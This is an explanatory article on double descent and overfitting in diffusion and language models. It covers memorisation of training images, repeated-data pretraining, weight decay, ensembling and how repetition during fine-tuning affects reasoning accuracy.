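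Each feature in this model has $d$ trainable weights, one per pixel, so at the peak the model has $nmd$ weights and $nmd$ numbers to predict. The U-Nets also peaked at roughly $nmd$ weights, about 17 million for 2,048 images with 8 draws each. Urfin and colleagues don't expect this rule to hold for every network design.

### Why the second descent ends badly

The best way to remove noise depends on which images are likely. For the true distribution of faces, the best prediction of the noise is proportional to the score, $\nabla_y \log P_t(y)$, where $P_t$ is the distribution of noisy images. The score points from a noisy image towards more likely ones. But the function that best fits the training data is the score we would get if the $n$ training faces were the only faces. A model that follows this "empirical score" exactly will reproduce its training images.

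Images with a single pixel show the difference. Suppose that the pixel's true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the training set contains just two images, with values $-1$ and $1$. To keep the formulas short, we add noise of standard deviation $s$ without shrinking the image first. The best guess for the clean value is then $y/(1+s^2)$ for the true distribution and $\tanh(y/s^2)$ for the training set. For a noisy value of $y = 0.3$:

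| Noise $s$ | Best guess, true distribution | Best guess, training set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

When there is little noise, a model should leave the pixel almost unchanged, but one that has learned the empirical score moves it all the way to its value in a training image. The final test loss was likewise worse at lower noise levels in both the U-Nets and the random-feature model.

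In the random-feature model, variance falls after the peak, much as it does in regression. Bias starts to grow before the peak and keeps growing until it levels off at a high value. The second descent therefore comes from smoother fitting. A larger model depends less on the particular noise draws, but averaging them out leaves it with the set of training images. Urfin and colleagues call this malign overfitting.

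The number of noise draws, $m$, determines how much increasing model size harms test loss. With $m = 1$, the random-feature model behaves like ordinary regression, and its test loss ends below the first minimum. The harm is already visible at $m = 2$. As $m$ grows without limit, the peak moves to infinitely large models, so test loss falls and then rises without a second descent.

Training typically uses each image with about 2,000 noise draws. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, the $nmd$ rule would put the peak at roughly 300 billion weights. Real diffusion models for CIFAR-10 are far smaller, so they end up on the rising part of the curve if they train for long enough.

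### Diffusion models that train for longer

Urfin and colleagues also saw epoch-wise double descent in their largest networks, which they trained on 2,048 images with 8 fixed noise draws. Test loss reached a minimum after about 10,000 updates, rose, and then fell again. In medium-sized networks, it fell and then rose, but did not fall again. As training went on, the networks fitted the noise draws used in training better than fresh noise on the same images, so the second fall in test loss is not evidence that they were learning more about faces.

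When diffusion models are trained with fresh noise at every step, whether double descent appears depends on the measure. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, trained U-Nets on parts of CIFAR-10. According to Urfin and colleagues, Marion and Wu found no double descent in test loss, but did find it over training time in measures of how closely the generated images match real ones as a group. The peak in those measures came when memorisation began.

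One such measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features a separate network computes for generated and real images. A model that copied its training set would get a good FID, so a late improvement may reflect copying. However, in one of Urfin and colleagues' smaller networks, FID kept improving after test loss had started to rise, even though almost none of the generated images were copies. Copying is therefore not the only reason image quality can improve while test loss worsens.

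Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured how long a model can train before it starts copying its training images. They trained a U-Net with 4 million weights on the same kind of photographs, using between 128 and 32,768 of them. They counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

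Image quality reached its best level after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training images. The model began copying training images after about 300 steps per image. With 1,000 images, it therefore generates good images without copying between about 100,000 and 300,000 steps. With 10,000 images, it can train for about 3 million steps before copying begins.

Copying starts later with a larger training set. The delay was the same when every step used the whole training set, so it doesn't happen because the network sees each image less often. Bonnaire and colleagues argue that networks learn smooth functions first, and that the true score is smooth while the empirical score changes abruptly around each training image. In their random-feature model, as in linear regression, strong directions are learned before weak ones, and the details of individual training images lie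 in the weak directions.

The case for early stopping is especially clear here, because late in training the network mostly memorizes the training set. When Urfin and colleagues stopped each U-Net at its lowest test loss, the peak disappeared and larger networks did steadily better. A large network stopped early had a lower test loss than any small network trained to the end.

### Language models that reread the same text

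A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Developers pretrain it on a large amount of general text, then often fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples.

A sentence can usually continue in several ways, but the training text contains only one of them. A language model that memorises that continuation becomes too confident in it, much as a classifier does when it fits a noisy label, even though the continuation is not wrong. The usual measure of this overfitting is validation loss, the average cross-entropy per token on held-out text.

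Most pretraining has used each text only once, so models have had little chance to overfit. As fresh text becomes scarce, researchers have started to test how many times a model can train on the same text. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) found that a token in the second epoch is worth 0.87 to 1.02 times a fresh one. A repeated token's value falls to half after about $2.7(D/N)^{0.24}$ epochs, where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $N$ the number of weights. With 20 tokens per weight, that is between five and six epochs. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reports pretraining runs with up to 200 billion repeated tokens, in which the number of useful epochs grew with the logarithm of the dataset's size.

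Validation loss rises after a language model repeats its training data enough times. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained Transformers on 10 million to 100 million tokens of web text. Validation loss was lowest after 9 to 14 epochs, and larger models reached their lowest loss sooner. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), validation loss was lowest at epoch 16 and rose continuously until training ended at epoch 100.

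In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026), a model with 134 million weights trained on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. Its validation loss rose steeply, from 4.97 around epoch 5 to 7.80 at epoch 32, which means the probability it typically gave the correct next token fell to about a seventeenth of its earlier value. Replacing some of the training tokens with random ones slightly lowered the minimum loss and reduced the later rise from 2.83 to 1.58.

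None of these runs had a second descent. But they were short compared with the image experiments, where the networks trained for 4,000 epochs or more, so the loss might have fallen later. Because the metric was loss, some of the rise could also come from overconfidence.

### Regularisation and model size

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model can get from 200 million tokens, given unlimited computing time. With standard settings, validation loss rose if a model trained for too many epochs. It also rose with model size. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, even after the researchers tuned the number of epochs for each.

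The remedy was much stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual 0.1. When weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs were all tuned, loss fell steadily as models grew from 150 million to 1.4 billion weights. This matches the result from linear regression, where the best penalty removes the peak. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) also found that the usual weight decay doesn't stop overfitting and that 0.3 and 0.5 work better. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) adds that smaller batches than usual help, probably because their noisier gradients act as regularisation.

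The training task matters as well. Diffusion language models learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next one. Training hides different tokens on each pass, so the model never faces quite the same task twice. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares both kinds of model on 100 million tokens:

| Validation loss | 140M weights | 257M weights | 664M weights |
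|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token model | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Diffusion model | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Diffusion model, strong weight decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |

The comparison favours the diffusion models because their figures come from each model's best epoch, while those for next-token models come from the end of training. Still, the smallest diffusion model kept improving until epoch 789 of 800. The largest did best at epoch 141 of 500, and it beat the smaller ones only with strong weight decay. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), where models trained on a billion tokens for 96 epochs, removing weight decay badly hurt the next-token models but hardly affected the diffusion models.

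### What averaging reveals about overfitted models

Experiments that combine several language models suggest that some of what the models learn while overfitting is useful. Kim and colleagues trained separate models on the same text and averaged their scores for each token. The models that worked best in large ensembles were more overfitted than the best single model. Doubling the number of epochs and halving the weight decay worked well at almost every size. Kim and colleagues suggest that overfitted members learn different aspects of the data.

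Yang and colleagues explain the effect with an ensemble of random-feature models that share a training set. The expected squared error of $E$ averaged models is

$$C + \frac{V}{E},$$

where $C$ is the part of the error that the models have in common and $V$ is the variance between them. Suppose that during the overfitting phase $C$ falls from 0.50 to 0.45 while $V$ rises from 0.05 to 0.20. The error of a single model rises from 0.55 to 0.65, but the error of an average of eight falls from 0.51 to 0.48. The models have been improving all along, and the variance has hidden it.

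In the calculation, which assumes no label noise and as many features as training examples, only $V$ keeps growing late in training. $C$ continues to fall if the true weights are no larger along weak directions than along strong ones. Otherwise, $C$ reaches a minimum and then rises slightly. Because the model's features are fixed, a falling $C$ means that the model is using its existing features better.

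In Yang and colleagues' language models, averaging also reduced the late rise in validation loss and moved the minimum to a later epoch. Four models together had a loss 0.16 lower than one model of twice the width with the same training compute.

Distilling an ensemble into a single network can preserve most of the ensemble's gain. Kim and colleagues' best single model with 300 million weights had a loss of 3.57, and an ensemble of eight had 3.32. They trained a new model of the original size on a mix of real text and text generated by the ensemble, and it reached 3.36. Part of that gain may come from distillation itself, because a model distilled from just one such model also did better than its teacher.

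### Where double descent appears in pretraining

The clearest case of double descent in language models is in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022). Hernandez, Brown and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on 100 billion tokens. In the most extreme runs, 90% of the tokens came from a small subset that the model read between 100 and 10,000 times, and it read the rest once. For several of these models, test loss fell, rose in the middle of training and fell again. When the repeated share was 50%, the rise became a long plateau.

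This differs from training repeatedly on a fixed dataset, because the model kept receiving new text. The fresh 10% amounts to 10 billion tokens, far more than in the other experiments on repetition. Once the model has memorised the repeated subset, that subset contributes little to the gradient, so the second descent may be mostly ordinary learning from the fresh text, which memorisation had interrupted.

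Hernandez and colleagues suggest that memorising takes up capacity. Their 800-million-weight models typically have a loss of about 2.0, and models half that size have a loss of about 2.2. If 10% of the training tokens are repeats, the larger model could memorise them with zero loss and do only as well as the smaller model on everything else. Its average training loss would be $0.9 \times 2.2 = 1.98$, slightly better than 2.0, so training favours memorisation even though the model gets worse on new text.

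Repeating a subset of the data should do the most damage when the subset is medium-sized, because a very small one takes little capacity to memorise and a large one repeated only a few times is too hard to memorise. When 10% of the tokens were repeated, the model with 800 million weights did worst when it read 0.1% of the data about 100 times, performing nearly as badly as a model with 340 million weights.

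*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in models with 34 to 344 million weights, again with 10% repeated tokens. The smallest model did worst with about 1,400 repeats of 50,000 tokens, and the largest with about 155 repeats of 4.5 million. At its worst, the largest model performed only as well as one trained without repeats on two thirds of the compute. Each point on these curves is a separate model trained with a different number of repeats, so the curves do not show test loss falling a second time during training.

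Hernandez and colleagues also tested how repeated training data affected copying, by giving a model the same paragraph of a Harry Potter book several times in a row. When repeated data made up 3% of the training tokens and was repeated the most harmful number of times, models copied only as well as ordinary models a third of their size, while their general test loss matched that of models only about 15% smaller. A one-layer model trained on repeated data gave the ending of the name "Potters" a probability below 4% in places where an ordinary model gave it more than 97%.

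Copying relies on induction heads, parts of the network that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. These heads were also disproportionately weak in the affected models. Memorisation had therefore damaged a general mechanism as well as the way the network used it. However, the comparison is between finished models, so it doesn't show whether the mechanism recovers during a second descent.

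Nakkiran and colleagues also found double descent in Transformers trained for translation, but studies of how language models improve with size generally don't find it. There is less evidence on late generalisation. Jeffares and van der Schaar wrote in 2025 that attempts to produce standard grokking in realistic settings had so far failed. They also cite work in which performance on unfamiliar kinds of data kept improving after ordinary validation performance had levelled off.

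### Fine-tuning past the lowest validation loss

In Kim and colleagues' pretraining experiments, models with lower validation loss also did better on other tests. In fine-tuning, a model can improve on other measures while its validation loss gets worse. In an early example, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that when they fine-tuned InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on human-written answers, validation loss began to rise after one epoch, but people preferred the answers of models that had trained for longer. Validation loss depends on the exact wording of the held-out answers, while people judge whether an answer is helpful. The result is consistent with the model making better use of what it had already learned, but human ratings can't rule out that it also learned new features.

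*The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* (2024) takes this much further. It trained language models on a small set of texts until their training loss was close to zero. When the models then wrote long passages by always choosing the most likely next token, the results were less repetitive than before and people preferred them, even though validation loss was worse. The models now put nearly all their probability on a single token. This sharpening alone can't explain the improvement, because it doesn't change which token is most likely, so training must also have changed how the models ranked the tokens. That could happen whether or not they learned new features.

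Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied models that learn to reason from long worked solutions. They gave every run the same 51,200 training steps, with one example per step, and varied how many different examples those steps covered. The table shows results for Olmo3-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, averaged over two sets of competition mathematics problems and one of graduate-level science questions:

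| Epochs | Different examples | Accuracy | Solved in at least one attempt | Training tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 40.1% | 75.7% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 54.1% | 84.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 68.5% | 98.0% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 73.7% | 100% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 71.5% | 100% |

Accuracy more than doubled with repetition and levelled off once the model had memorised its examples, while loss on held-out solutions rose substantially and the model became more confident. Each row is a separate run with a different amount of data, so the table does not show a single model improving as its validation loss rises. Too much repetition hurt a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, whose accuracy peaked at 29.1% after 8 epochs and fell to 12.4% after 128.

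Much of the gain came from models finishing their reasoning more often, since an unfinished attempt gives no answer. Models that had seen each example once finished 24% of attempts, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs. If those rates apply to the runs in the table, about 70% of finished attempts were correct after one epoch and 44% after 32. The one-epoch model probably finished mainly the easier problems, but the comparison suggests that repetition helped the model finish its reasoning more than it improved the reasoning itself.

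Another experiment supports the same interpretation. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones, and after 16 epochs it gave higher accuracy on two of the three tests. The wrong solutions may have come from harder problems, which could have made them more instructive. Still, wrong answers should reduce the accuracy of a model that was learning new mathematics from its examples. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition brings out abilities the model already has, which would mean that the model is making better use of old features. They didn't find a definite cause or measure the features.

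Skills that a model gains through repetition may also be easier to lose. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), one model learned to reason by training on a few solutions repeated many times, and another by training on a wider set. Both solved about 95% of test problems when the researchers started the reasoning for them. After further training on unrelated data, the model that had learned by repetition lost more of its skill. Telling it to continue with the word "Wait", or preventing it from stopping, recovered less than half of the loss, but five updates of reasoning training recovered nearly all of it. That is probably too few to teach the skill from scratch, so most of it must have survived in the weights.
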